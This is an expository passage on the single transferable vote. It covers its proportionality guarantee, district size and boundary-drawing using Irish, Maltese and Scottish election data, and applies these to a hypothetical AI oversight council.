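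### Parties and personal characteristics

STV guarantees a minimum number of seats to groups identified from the ballots themselves, and a seat or two often depends on transfers. This differs from the common use of "proportional", which means that each party's share of the seats matches its share of first preferences.

In a four-seat district, three parties might have 38, 32 and 30 first preferences, with each party's supporters ranking its two candidates on top. The quota is 21 votes, so each party is guaranteed one seat. A party-list system would probably give the fourth seat to the largest party. Under STV, the parties have 17, 11 and 9 votes left after each wins a seat. The third party's remaining candidate is eliminated, and if those nine votes go to the second party, it wins the last seat by 20 votes to 17. The party with 32% of first preferences then has two seats, while the party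 with 38% has one. Whether that is a distortion depends on whether second choices should count, and the third party's voters would presumably say they should.

Even party proportionality has no single measure. Gallagher (1991), in *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems*, argued that each of the main methods for sharing out seats embodies its own idea of proportionality and produces its own index of departures from it. This helps explain why findings about the Droop and Hare quotas seem to conflict. STV's guarantee protects smaller groups under Droop than under Hare, but Lijphart found that in party-list systems based on quotas, a lower quota makes the result less proportional. In one of his examples, changing from Hare to Droop moves a seat from a small party to the largest one.

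Supporters of the Hare quota also say it helps small parties. It can, because a large party uses more votes on each seat and has fewer left for the next. But it can also leave a majority of voters with a minority of the seats. *Hare vs Droop* (Difford, 2021) gives an example with 960 voters and three seats, in which 510 voters prefer one party's two candidates and 450 prefer another's. With a Hare quota of 320, the larger party's first candidate has 340 votes and passes on only 20. The second candidate reaches 190 and is eliminated, and the smaller party takes two of the three seats. With a Droop quota of 241, the first candidate passes on 99 votes, which is enough to elect the second.

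Descriptive representation, in which the members of a body resemble the people they represent in sex, nationality, occupation or some other characteristic, is another separate aim. STV's guarantee depends on how voters rank candidates, so it doesn't cover a group whose members share a characteristic but vote for different people. If half of the example council's voters were women and they divided among the candidates much as the men did, all four winners could be men. Winners don't have to resemble their own supporters either, so the open-weight developers could elect a lawyer who had never trained a model. Ensuring a particular mix of members would require another rule, such as the reserved co-chairs of the EU's Advisory Forum or the UN panel's limit on members of the same nationality.

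### What the guarantee depends on

Voters form a solid coalition only if they all rank the same candidates on top, so a ballot that places even one outsider among those candidates doesn't count towards it. If four of the 24 civil society voters had put A1 between C1 and C2, only 20 would have remained in the coalition for C1 and C2, one short of a quota. The 33 voters who put A1, C1 and C2 on top would still have been entitled to a seat, but A1 could have filled it. Real voters often mix candidates in this way, and some researchers have proposed stronger criteria that cover looser groups.

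The group also needs enough candidates. If the large developers had nominated only L1, their 45 votes would have won them only one seat. L1 would have kept 21 votes, and the other 24 would have gone to A1, who would have won easily.

The votes have to be in one district, since Woodall claims proportionality only "within each constituency". Suppose the example council had two districts, each with 50 voters, two seats and a quota of 17. Civil society would be sure of a seat if all 24 of its voters lived in the same district, but not if 12 lived in each.

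The guarantee also requires that no one can control the number of ballots. The proof allows for any way other voters might mark their ballots, but it assumes that the number of ballots is fixed. Another 20 ballots, whoever cast them, would raise the quota to 25 and leave the 24 civil society voters without a guaranteed seat.

Representation depends on two further conditions that the count can't ensure. First, the ballots have to express what the voters want, because the count treats careless and considered rankings alike. If voters misjudge the candidates, copy a ranking from a party leaflet or leave the choice to software that misunderstands them, the coalition that wins the seats may not be one they would recognise as their own. Second, the seats have to bring influence. Civil society is sure of one member out of four, but if the council decides everything by simple majority, the other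 three can outvote that member every time.

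## Seats per district: what Irish local elections show

STV's proportionality guarantee applies separately in each district, so the minimum size of group it protects depends on the district's number of seats. In a district with S seats, a solid coalition needs just over 1 ÷ (S + 1) of the valid votes to be sure of one seat, and just over twice that share to be sure of two.

| Seats in the district | Secures one seat (just over) | Secures two seats (just over) | Quota with 10,000 ballots |
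|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 2,501 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 2,001 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 1,667 |
| 6 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 1,429 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 1,251 |
| 8 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 1,112 |
| 9 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 1,001 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 910 |

Extra seats make the most difference in small districts. Going from three seats to five lowers the threshold by more than eight percentage points, while going from eight to ten lowers it by two.

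In 2009, Dublin's five-seat Artane-Whitehall district had a quota of 2,709 votes, or 16.7% of the 16,253 valid ballots (Dublin City Council, 2020). In 2024, a six-seat Dublin district had a quota of 2,076, or 14.3% of 14,530 valid ballots (Dublin City Council, 2024). A group can still win a seat with fewer votes than the quota, especially if other ballots run out of choices, as 873 did in the six-seat district.

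### Votes and seats in 2024

On 7 June 2024, Irish voters elected 949 members of 31 city and county councils from 166 local electoral areas (LEAs). Each LEA had between three and seven seats, with an average of 5.7. At that average, a group needed about 15% of the votes to be sure of a seat.

According to IrishCentral (2024), Fianna Fáil won 248 seats with 22.9% of first preferences, and Fine Gael won 245 with 23%. In the full results, both parties won a larger share of seats than of first preferences.

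| Party or group | First preferences | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Gael | 23.0% | 245 | 25.8% |
| Fianna Fáil | 22.9% | 248 | 26.1% |
| Independents | 20.9% | 186 | 19.6% |
| Sinn Féin | 11.8% | 102 | 10.7% |
| Labour | 5.3% | 56 | 5.9% |
| Greens | 3.6% | 23 | 2.4% |
| Social Democrats | 3.4% | 35 | 3.7% |
| Aontú | 2.1% | 8 | 0.8% |
| People Before Profit–Solidarity | 1.5% | 13 | 1.4% |
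| Others | 5.5% | 33 | 3.5% |

The most widely used measure of such gaps, according to Gallagher, in *Electoral systems*, is the least squares index. To calculate it, take the difference between each party's percentage of the votes and its percentage of the seats, and square each difference. Then add up the squares, halve the total and take the square root:

index = √(½ × Σ(vote % − seat %)²)

A perfectly proportional result scores 0. The figures in the table give an index of 3.8, or 3.7 if each small party under "Others" counts separately. By comparison, *The electoral system used to elect Ireland's MEPs* gives averages of 5.8 for Irish general elections from 2002 to 2020 and 13.0 for British ones from 2005 to 2019. Britain elects its parliament from single-seat districts without transfers.

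The Irish local figure may make the results look slightly more proportional than they were, because it is calculated as if all independents were one party. People who voted for a losing independent in Cork gain nothing when a different independent wins in Donegal.

Where a party's voters live also matters. 100% Redress, which campaigns for the owners of homes built with defective concrete blocks, won four seats, all in Donegal, with only 7,400 votes. A new group called The Irish People ran 57 candidates around the country and won 13,134 votes but no seats.

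### Larger districts in 2014, smaller ones in 2019

Irish governments have changed the number of seats in local electoral areas (LEAs) several times. Kavanagh (2010), in *Does Size Matter?*, counted 182 LEAs at the 2009 elections, after new rules had raised the normal minimum from three seats to four and left the maximum at seven. Before the 2014 elections, the government abolished the town councils and merged older areas into municipal districts, most of which also served as LEAs. LEAs then had six to ten seats.

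Some of the new areas were very large, and councillors complained about the distances. The terms for the next review, which appear in the Local Electoral Area Boundary Committees' *Review of Galway County and Galway City Local Electoral Areas* (2018), set a range of five to seven seats per LEA. Outside Dublin and the cities of Cork and Galway, an LEA could have three or four seats if it would otherwise be too large. Local Electoral Area Boundary Committee No. 1 (2018) replaced 102 LEAs with 127 across councils with a total of 717 members. This cut the average from 7.0 seats to 5.6, and 22 of the new LEAs had only three or four.

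The next table compares the last four elections. "Radical left" means People Before Profit, the Socialist Party and the alliances that the Socialist Party later formed.

| Election | Average seats per LEA | Greens: votes / seats | Radical left: votes / seats | Least squares index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4.9 | 2.3% / 0.3% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 5.0 |
| 2014 | about 7 | 1.6% / 1.3% | 2.9% / 3.0% | 3.3 |
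| 2019 | 5.7 | 5.5% / 5.2% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 5.7 | 3.6% / 2.4% | 1.5% / 1.4% | 3.7 |

Shortly before the districts shrank again, Moran, the Green Party's spokesman on political reform, argued against the change in *Cutting constituency sizes will cut left wing councillors by 75%*. He wrote that the Greens and the radical left won about 5% of the votes in both 2009 and 2014, but 1% of the seats in 2009 and 4% in 2014. The official results support this, apart from generous rounding of the vote shares. Together these parties won 4.0% of the votes and 12 of 883 seats (1.4%) in 2009, then 4.5% of the votes and 40 of 949 seats (4.2%) in 2014.

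The most striking case is the Greens, who lost more than a third of their votes between the two elections but went from three seats to 12. Larger districts could well explain this. A party with 8% of first preferences in a five-seat LEA has about half a quota, so its candidate will probably be eliminated early. In a seven-seat LEA, the same 8% is nearly two-thirds of a quota, and the candidate has a better chance of staying in the count long enough to collect transfers.

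But other things also changed between 2009 and 2014. In 2009 the Greens were in government with Fianna Fáil during a financial crisis, and supporters of other parties had good reason to rank them low. By 2014 the Greens were out of government and Labour was in. Quinlivan (2015), in *The 2014 local elections in the Republic of Ireland*, notes that candidates heavily criticised the government's austerity policies throughout the campaign. Labour lost 81 of its 132 seats, which created openings for other left-wing parties, and the radical left's vote share rose from 1.7% to 2.9%.

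The 2014 reform also gave a larger share of council seats to Dublin, where the radical left is strongest. The four Dublin councils grew from 130 seats to 183, while the rest of the country gained only 13. The Greens and the radical left won 40 seats, 28 of them in Dublin, where they had won eight in 2009. On its own, the 41% increase in Dublin seats would have raised those eight to only about 11, so it explains a small part of the gain.

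Moran predicted that a return to smaller districts would cut the number of Green and left-wing councillors by 75%. Instead, the combined total for the Greens and the radical left rose from 40 seats to 60 in 2019. According to the Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *Local Elections 2019* (2019), the Greens won 49 seats with 5.5% of first preferences, more than three times their 2014 share. Moran's forecast assumed that votes would stay the same, so comparing it with the 2019 result is not a fair test of the effect of district size.

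The radical left is a better test, but its results are mixed. In 2019 its vote fell by about a third and its seats fell by 61%, from 28 to 11, which seems to support Moran. But in 2024, in districts of the same size, it won 13 seats with a smaller share of the vote. The overall index of disproportionality also shows no clear link to district size. It was the lowest of the four results in 2019, after the districts had shrunk, and rose by more than a point in 2024, when the average district size had not changed.

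The Irish results therefore leave the size of the effect uncertain. The jump between 2009 and 2014 fits the arithmetic, especially for the Greens, but swings in support and transfers can change a small party's seat count as much as adding or removing one or two seats per district can.

### Large and small districts at the same election

Kavanagh compared districts within the 2009 election, which avoids the problem of changing governments. Fianna Fáil averaged 26.1% of the vote in local electoral areas (LEAs) with three or four seats and 24.7% in those with six or seven. Labour's average was also lower in the larger LEAs (12.6% against 16.2%), while the averages were higher for Sinn Féin (7.3% against 6.2%) and for independents and other small parties (20.2% against 15.7%). Fine Gael did best in the smallest LEAs and worst in those with five seats. The Green vote and turnout hardly varied.

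These figures are shares of votes, so they don't show how many seats a given vote would win. They may reflect small parties and independents campaigning harder, or voters taking them more seriously, where the threshold is lower. The larger LEAs may also have been in places where such candidates were already popular. Small differences deserve little weight, because Kavanagh's counts of LEAs at each size add up to 931 seats, but the councils had 883.

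The pattern is clearer for women candidates. No woman stood in 28% of the four-seat LEAs, compared with 7% to 9% of the larger ones. This is partly because larger districts attract more candidates, but women also made up a bigger share of the candidates there, 20.2% in LEAs with six or seven seats against 17.9% in those with three or four. Kavanagh (2015), in *An evolving political landscape*, likewise found that the larger areas of 2014 created openings for new candidates. Women's share of council seats rose that year, as Moran pointed out, but it rose again, from about 21% to 23.7%, when the districts shrank in 2019.

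The number of districts matters as well as their size. Irish general elections use about 40 constituencies with around four seats each, so a party that is unlucky in one may be lucky in another. European elections in Ireland use only three, with an average of 4.67 seats each, so luck has much less chance to even out. *The electoral system used to elect Ireland's MEPs* gives an average index of 12.4 for the five European elections from 2004 to 2024, nearly as high as the British figure. In 2024 Fine Gael and Fianna Fáil won 57% of the seats with 41% of the votes. The parties in fifth, sixth and seventh place won no seats, but the party in eighth place won one.

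### Dividing the example council

A small council with two or three districts would face the same problem as the European elections. Suppose again that the example council has two districts, each with 50 voters, two seats and a quota of 17, and that each group runs one candidate in each district.

| | Large developers | Open-weight developers | Civil society | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 23 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
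| District 2 | 22 | 11 | 12 | 5 |

In District 1, the large developers' candidate wins at once, and the candidate's six surplus votes go to the auditor, whom large developers rank next. The auditor now has ten votes, still the fewest, and drops out. All ten go to the civil society candidate, who beats the open-weight candidate by 22 votes to 11. The result is the same in District 2, where the surplus is five votes.

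The large developers and civil society now have two seats each. In the undivided election, civil society won one seat with 24 votes and the open-weight developers won one with 22. The voters' preferences are the same, but the open-weight developers now have no seats. Their 11 voters in each district are six short of a quota.

If 17 of the 22 had been in one district, they would have been certain of a seat, compared with the 21 they need when the council is a single district. Dividing the electorate makes it easier for a group concentrated in one district to win a seat and harder for a group that is spread out. A group spread evenly over the two districts needs 33 voters, 17 in one and 16 in the other, to be sure of one seat.

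With four single-seat districts of 25 voters, the gap is even wider. The quota in each district is 13, so a group of 13 voters in one district is sure of a seat, while a group of 48, with 12 in each district, could win none.

### Who draws the boundaries

Since the same votes can produce different councils, a party can gain from controlling how districts are drawn. Irish governments used this power for decades. Kavanagh's *All Changed, Changed Utterly?* (2014) describes how the average Dáil constituency shrank from 5.25 seats in 1923 as governments abolished the largest ones. The number of three-seat constituencies rose from six to 26 by the redrawings of 1969 and 1974. This favoured Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, because few smaller parties could reach a quarter of the vote.

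Three-seat districts also magnify a narrow lead. Just over half the votes secures two of the three seats. In a four-seat district, the same share still secures only two seats, and securing a third takes just over 60%. In 1974 James Tully, the minister responsible for boundaries in a coalition of Fine Gael and Labour, drew a map that observers expected to favour the coalition at the next election. But in 1977 votes swung heavily to Fianna Fáil and the map helped that party instead, an outcome political scientists still call a Tullymander.

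Transfers make the effects of this kind of manipulation harder to predict under STV. Fianna Fáil's 1969 redrawing of the boundaries helped it win that year's election, but so did the reluctance of Fine Gael and Labour voters to rank each other's candidates. By 1973 the two parties had agreed a common platform, their voters transferred to each other more often, and they won despite the boundaries.

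District boundaries can even reverse an election result, as happened in Malta in 1981. The Nationalist Party won about 51% of first preferences, but Labour won 34 of the 65 seats. Malta had 13 districts with five seats each, and just over half the votes in a district secured three seats. A party could therefore win 34 seats by taking three in each of eight districts and two in each of the other five, even if it lost those five by wide margins. Malta amended its constitution in 1987 to give extra seats to a party that wins a majority of the votes but not of the seats.

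After the 1977 election, Fianna Fáil kept a promise to have independent commissions draw Dáil boundaries, starting in 1980. A permanent body under a High Court judge followed in 1997, and The Electoral Commission's *Dáil and European Parliament Review 2023* shows that a standing commission now does the work. But the law requires every Dáil constituency to have three, four or five seats, so the commission cannot create larger ones.

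Ministers have more control over local boundaries. A minister appoints an independent committee and tells it how many seats an LEA may have. The minister must publish the committee's report, but need only "have regard to" it when making the final decision. The committee must try to keep the number of people per councillor within 10% of the average for each council.

An independent body can stop a minister from moving a boundary by a few streets to save a colleague, but it has little influence over whether districts have three seats or seven if the government has already decided. Opposition parties protested for this reason in 1988, when the government's instructions to the Dáil commission all but ruled out five-seat constituencies. The commission's report never took effect.

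### Replacing a member between elections

A council's balance can change between elections when a member leaves. Irish councils fill vacancies by co-option, in which the remaining councillors appoint a replacement. If the departing member stood for a party, that party nominates the replacement.

Irish councillors often leave their seats between elections. Kavanagh's (2024) running count since the last local elections had reached 97 departures by 5 November 2026, equal to 10.2% of the 949 seats. Voters had elected 91 of those who left, and the other six had been co-opted. Most left for the Dáil or the Senate. In 15 cases, a relative replaced the departing councillor.

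Co-option preserves the balance between parties, but it lets a party choose someone no voter ranked. It also works poorly for independents, who have no party to nominate a successor. Scottish councils and the Dáil hold by-elections instead. In a by-election for one seat, a minority that won its seat through a proportional count has to win a majority to keep it.

A third method, generally used in Tasmania and Malta, is to recount the ballots that elected the departing member, this time for the candidates who lost. The choice of method could change the example council, for instance if O1, the open-weight developers' only member, resigned.

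- Under co-option, the open-weight developers nominate a successor and keep the seat.
- In a by-election, all 100 people vote again and the quota is 51. The large developers have 45 votes, civil society 24, the open-weight developers 22 and the auditors nine. If each group ranks the others in the same order as before, the auditors' votes go to civil society, and so do the open-weight developers' votes after their candidate drops out. Civil society wins the seat by 55 votes to 45.
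- In a recount of O1's 22 papers, all of them go to A1, the auditor, whom those voters ranked second.

The recount follows the preferences of the voters whose representative left, but here it cannot give them another representative from their own group, because the group nominated only one candidate. A group that wants to guard against this has to nominate an extra candidate. The ballots may also be several years out of date. Still, a recount needs no new election and leaves the choice to voters, which would suit a body whose members don't belong to parties.

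### Adding a seat

A new body might well grow. If it adds a seat and recounts the ballots, STV does not guarantee that all the existing members will keep their seats.

*Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) describes the 2017 election in the Buckie ward of Moray, where four candidates competed for three seats and Gordon McDonald came last. On the same ballots, he would have won a seat if there had been only one or two.

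This can happen because the quota depends on the number of seats. With two seats it is 1,047, so Tim Eagle, with 1,060 first preferences, has only 13 votes to pass on. Gordon Cowie gets about seven of them and is eliminated with 680. Enough of Cowie's votes then go to McDonald to put him ahead of Sonya Warren, by about 850 to 830, and he takes the second seat. With three seats the quota is 786, so Eagle has 274 votes to pass on. Cowie receives 153 of them and is elected. Most of Cowie's votes therefore stay with him, and McDonald falls 24 votes behind Warren.

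Such cases are rare. Graham-Squire and McCune found that in nine of 1,049 Scottish elections for two or more seats, a winner would have lost their place as the number of seats rose. They also point out that people might vote differently if they knew there were fewer seats. The example council does not have this problem. With a fifth seat, the quota would fall to 17, the four members would stay, and A1 would join them.

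Aziz and colleagues designed the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which prevents this problem and still satisfies the proportionality guarantee. It fills the seats one at a time, so a larger council always includes everyone on the smaller one. Each set of candidates counts as a possible party, and its votes are those of its solid coalition. A set's claim to the next seat is its votes divided by one more than the number of seats its candidates already hold. The set with the largest claim gets the seat, and the same comparison among smaller sets inside it then narrows the choice to one candidate.

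Suppose everyone on the example council ranks every candidate, and the 55 voters outside the large developers put L1 and L2 last. All 55 then have O1, A1, C1 and C2 in their top four places, which gives that set the strongest claim to the first seat. Within that set, 33 voters have A1, C1 and C2 in their top three places, 24 of those have C1 and C2 in their top two, and 13 of the 24 rank C1 first, so C1 takes the seat.

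The claim of the 55 voters falls to 27.5, so the large developers, whose claim is 45, take the second seat for L1. Their claim then drops to 22.5, and the third seat goes back to the 55. O1 gets it because the 22 open-weight voters have no member yet, while the 33 who prefer A1, C1 and C2 already have C1. The fourth seat goes to L2. STV elects the same four people, but a fifth seat would go to C2 under this rule and to A1 under STV.

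A rule that keeps every earlier winner as seats are added may be unable to elect a compromise candidate to a single seat, because the proportionality guarantee can exclude that candidate once there are several seats. Aziz and colleagues also prove that no such rule can satisfy even the weakest of a family of newer fairness criteria for ranked ballots. A council that expects to keep the same number of seats has little reason to accept these limits, but one that plans to add members during a term might.

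### Dividing an AI body by region or sector

Thresholds are calculated the same way for any electorate, but the main Irish reason for keeping districts small doesn't apply to a council that oversees an AI system. Irish councillors represent places, and a local electoral area that stretches across half a county is hard to serve. Members of an AI council would have no geographic area to serve, and their voters could cast ballots online.

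Regional districts would help groups whose members are mostly in one region, such as the companies in a technology hub. Open-weight developers, auditors and campaigners are probably scattered across many regions, as The Irish People's supporters were. A global body might still want regional seats to keep wealthy countries from filling the whole council. But if each region elected only one or two members, small groups within every region would win no seats.

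Districts by sector would put scattered colleagues in the same district, but someone would have to decide how many seats each sector should get. Suppose the example council gave two seats to the 67 company voters and two to the 33 voters from civil society and the auditors. A vote in the smaller district would then carry twice the weight of a company vote. The quota in the company district would be 23. L1 would win easily, and L2 and O1 would tie for the last seat with 22 votes each. If the companies had three seats and the others one, the result would be the same as in the undivided election.

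Irish committees divide seats by population, so they can settle this kind of question with a census. Nobody has a comparable count of the people with a stake in AI, or an agreed way to compare a developer with a member of the public. Irish voters also have to vote in the district where they live, while a company that both develops and deploys models might be able to choose the sector where its vote would count most.

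A small council could avoid all of this by electing everyone in a single district, but the list of candidates would be long. *The electoral system used to elect Ireland's MEPs* doubts that STV would be workable in European elections even with two seven-seat constituencies, because so many people stand. Irish voters did, however, use it in local electoral areas with as many as ten seats in 2014, so a single district would probably be manageable for a council of that size or smaller. With ten seats, a group with a tenth of the votes could be sure of one wherever its members were, while with four seats it would need just over a fifth.

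## Groups whose members do not vote alike

The 24 civil society voters in the example council were sure of a seat because they all ranked C1 and C2 above everyone else. Suppose instead that six of C2's 11 supporters care a great deal about testing AI systems. They still rank C2 first, but put the auditor, A1, second and C1 third. The other ballots stay the same.

The count runs as before until C2 drops out. L1, L2 and O1 have seats by then, and one seat is left.

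| Candidate | Before C2 drops out | After, with the original ballots | After, if six voters put A1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 13 | 24 | 18 |
| A1 | 13 | 13 | 19 |
| C2 | 11 | – | – |

A1 takes the last seat by one vote, and civil society has no member on the council. The solid coalition for C1 and C2 has shrunk from 24 voters to 18, three short of the quota, so STV's proportionality guarantee no longer applies to it.

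### Whether civil society should have kept its seat

There is a decent case for this result. The six voters ranked A1 above C1, and A1 was elected. Of the 100 voters, 82 prefer A1 to C1. The 33 voters who rank A1, C1 and C2 as their top three still have the one seat the guarantee gives them.

On the other hand, all 24 civil society voters, more than a quota, prefer C2 to each of the four winners. C2 lost because of the order of elimination. C1's 13 supporters all ranked C2 second, so if C1 had been eliminated first, C2 would have had 24 votes and won the seat. Civil society would also have won the seat by nominating C2 alone, though not by nominating C1 alone. The count followed the six ballots correctly, but it is hard to see why C1's lead of two first preferences should decide whether 24 people have a representative.

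A group can still win its seat when its members cross over. If the six had put L1 second and C1 third, their ballots would have skipped L1, who already had a seat, and gone to C1. The ballots would also have skipped a minor candidate who had already been eliminated. Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, quote the economist Nicolaus Tideman's complaint that the "nearly solid support" of voters who include one such candidate "counts for nothing". The guarantee doesn't cover these voters, but they can still win a seat in the count. They risk losing it if the outsider they rank above their own candidate is still competing for the same seat.

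### How often Scottish coalitions are large enough

Ballot records from Scottish council elections are public, so researchers can check how often real voters form solid coalitions. The elections are fairly small, with a median of 4,863 voters according to *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026). Bardal and colleagues worked out which sets of winners would have met the proportionality guarantee in 1,070 of these elections, held between 2007 and 2022. Most of the 1,070 elections filled three or four seats from six to nine candidates.

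| What the guarantee required | Elections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because every possible set of winners met it | 294 | 27.5% |
| One seat for one coalition | 592 | 55.3% |
| Seats for several coalitions | 184 | 17.2% |

In more than four-fifths of the elections, then, the guarantee settled one seat at most.

Bardal and colleagues also ran the ballots through sequential ranked-choice voting, a method used in Utah that fills each seat in a separate majority contest. Just over half the voters can win every seat under this method, so it is not proportional. It chose different winners from Scottish STV in 485 of the elections, yet it broke the guarantee in only nine. Since a majoritarian method broke the guarantee so rarely, meeting it can't be the whole reason for calling STV's results proportional.

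### How the threshold changes the finding

These figures depend on how many ballots a coalition needs. Bardal and colleagues use the Hare threshold, which is a third of the ballots in a three-seat ward, although Scottish officials count with the Droop quota, which is just over a quarter. Under the Droop quota, the 27.5% could fall but not rise, because more coalitions would have a claim. The paper gives no Droop figures, so measuring the change would require going back to the ballots.

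The difference can be large, as in the 2012 election in Midlothian's ward 2, where the Scottish and Meek counts produced different winners. With 5,132 voters and three seats, the Hare threshold was 1,711 and the Droop quota 1,284. Bardal and colleagues list every solid coalition, and the most important are below.

| Solid coalition | Ballots | Hare threshold (1,711) | Droop quota (1,284) |
|---|---|---|---|
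| Milligan and Milliken (Labour) | 1,624 | 87 short | One seat |
| Milligan alone | 1,574 | 137 short | One seat |
| Constable and Munro (Scottish National Party) | 1,277 | 434 short | 7 short |
| Constable alone | 1,257 | 454 short | 27 short |
| Baxter alone (Greens) | 671 | 1,040 short | 613 short |

There are 35 ways to choose three winners from seven candidates. Under the Hare threshold no coalition is large enough, so all 35 pass. Under the Droop quota Milligan has to win, which leaves 15 ways to choose the other two. With seven more ballots for the Scottish National Party (SNP) pair, Constable or Munro would also have had to win, and only nine sets would have passed.

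In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024) used both the Hare and Droop thresholds on a smaller group of Scottish elections, those with a spoiler (a losing candidate whose withdrawal would have changed who won). The Hare version of the guarantee ruled out little, and nothing in 21 of these elections, but the Droop version was quite restrictive. Many of these contests were very close, so they may not be typical.

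Even so, Midlothian supports Bardal and colleagues' broader point that parties' supporters don't vote as blocs. Labour's two candidates had 2,099 first preferences, but 475 of those voters, or 23%, did not put the other Labour candidate second. Of the SNP's 1,615 voters, 21% did not put the party's other candidate second. If all 1,615 had ranked both SNP candidates in their top two places, the party would have been well over the Droop quota.

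### Ballots that stop early

Some of the missing voters stopped ranking candidates early. Of the nearly 5.5 million ballots in Bardal and colleagues' data, about 14% rank only one candidate, 58% rank fewer candidates than there were seats, and only 13% are complete. A ballot that names only Milligan belongs to the coalition for Milligan alone, so it adds nothing to Labour's claim to a second seat.

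To find out how much this mattered, Bardal and colleagues filled in the missing rankings. If ten ballots ranked A, B and C and then stopped, they assigned the ten fourth places in the same proportions as on longer ballots that began the same way. They repeated this place by place, and filled in the rest at random once too few longer ballots remained to copy. Coalitions grew only slightly. The share of elections in which every set of winners passed fell from 27.5% to 21.8%, and the number in which sequential ranked-choice voting broke the guarantee rose from nine to 55.

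Their example from Glasgow's ward 20 in 2022 shows why completing the ballots changed so little. Labour's two candidates had 38.4% of first preferences, but only about 31.3% of voters ranked both of them on top. Completing the ballots raised that to 32.4%, still just short of the third that the Hare threshold requires for one of three seats. Most of the remaining gap came from people who had put another party's candidate between the two. (Under the Droop quota, Labour had enough for one seat either way.)

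The completed ballots are guesses. They assume that people who stopped early would have continued like those who didn't, but some may have stopped because they knew nothing about the other candidates. Still, the example council is also consistent with the conclusion that crossing over matters more than stopping early. If the six C2 voters had ranked nobody else, the solid coalition would again have been 18, but C1 would have beaten A1 by 18 votes to 13.

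Truncated ballots can still decide a close election, because a ballot for a losing candidate is counted when the quota is set, even if it can't help anyone else. In East Ayrshire in 2012, removing 20 ballots that ranked only Holden, a losing candidate, would have changed the winners (Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune, *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections*, 2024).

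### A graded measure of proportionality

Since so many sets of winners pass, Bardal and colleagues devised a way to grade them. They lower the number of ballots needed for a seat until some coalition has a claim that the winners don't meet. For a coalition claiming a given number of seats, the strength of the claim is

(ballots in the coalition ÷ seats claimed) ÷ (all ballots ÷ seats to fill)

Each set of winners gets a score equal to the strength of the strongest claim it leaves unmet. A low score is good because it means only small coalitions have unmet claims.

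After the Scottish count in Midlothian, the strongest unmet claim was Labour's to a second seat. Its 1,624 ballots, divided by two seats, came to 812 per seat, for a score of 0.47. The Meek count gave Labour that seat but left out Baxter's 671 supporters, for a score of 0.39, the best possible. Using exact Droop quotas would multiply both scores by four-thirds without changing their order, so this measure largely avoids the argument about thresholds.

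It also gives an answer for the example council, where filling the fourth seat with C1 scores better than filling it with A1. If A1 takes the seat, the strongest unmet claim comes from the 18 voters who rank C1 and C2 highest, and the score is 0.72. If C1 takes it, the strongest unmet claim is to a second seat for the wider group of 33 voters who support A1, C1 and C2, and the score improves to 0.66.

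Seating the four candidates with the most first preferences, without transferring any votes, would have produced that better council. Filling seats this way is called the single non-transferable vote. In Scotland, it produced the best possible score in 901 of the 1,070 elections, compared with 856 for Scottish STV and 819 for the Meek count.

The measure partly explains why STV appears to do badly here. On average, 57% of the claims that shaped the best possible result were for a single candidate, and such a claim is just a count of first preferences. The ballots also came from elections where parties and voters knew votes would transfer. If first preferences alone had mattered, a party with two candidates would have risked losing both.

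Brubach and colleagues simulated that risk by adding a near-copy of an existing candidate to the ballots of 999 Scottish elections. They placed the copy just above the original on half the ballots that ranked the original and just below on the rest. Under the single non-transferable vote, 793 elections had at least one winner who would have lost their seat if copied, with the copy losing too. Under Scottish STV, no election did. The good scores are therefore weak evidence of how the simpler method would work in an election where people knew it was in use.

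### Stronger criteria

Brill and Peters proposed a guarantee for looser groups called rank-PJR+, where PJR stands for proportional justified representation. It covers any group of voters who all rank the same losing candidate within some cut-off, such as the top two places, even if the rest of their rankings differ. If the group is large enough for a certain number of seats, at least that many winners must each appear within the cut-off on at least one member's ballot.

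STV can fail this test. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) gives an example in which four voters, each with a different favourite, fill two seats. Two of them rank candidate b second, and the other two rank c second. Nobody ranks b or c first, so STV eliminates both immediately. Depending on how the remaining ties are broken, the second pair's favourites can then win both seats. The first pair are half the electorate and agreed on b, but no candidate that either of them ranked in the top two is elected.

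The council with A1 passes this test. All 24 civil society voters rank C2 in their top two, but six of them also rank A1 there, which is enough for the group to count as represented. The other 18 may still feel unrepresented.

A different criterion, local stability, does rule that council out. It requires that no group of voters at least as large as the quota all prefer the same losing candidate to every winner. The 24 civil society voters all prefer C2 to every winner, so the council fails under the Droop quota of 21 but passes under the Hare quota of 25. Replacing A1 with C1 makes the council stable under both quotas.

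Sometimes no set of winners is locally stable. Suppose three voters fill one seat and rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Whoever wins, two of the three voters prefer the same loser to the winner. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (Aziz, Elkind and colleagues, 2017) therefore requires a voting rule to choose a stable set only when one exists.

This may not be much of an obstacle in practice. Bardal and colleagues found that a stable set existed in every Scottish election they studied, at least with the Hare threshold. Brubach and colleagues checked the winners in each election that had a spoiler under Scottish STV. Most of these contests were close, and STV can fail local stability and a criterion stronger than rank-PJR+, but the winners met both in every election, under both thresholds.

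STV does meet one stronger criterion, which Micha and Kizilkaya call robust proportionality for solid coalitions. It guarantees a group the number of seats it would have if it were solid, minus one for each outside candidate whom any member ranks above one of the group's own. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, reached an equivalent condition in the same month and also proved that STV satisfies it.

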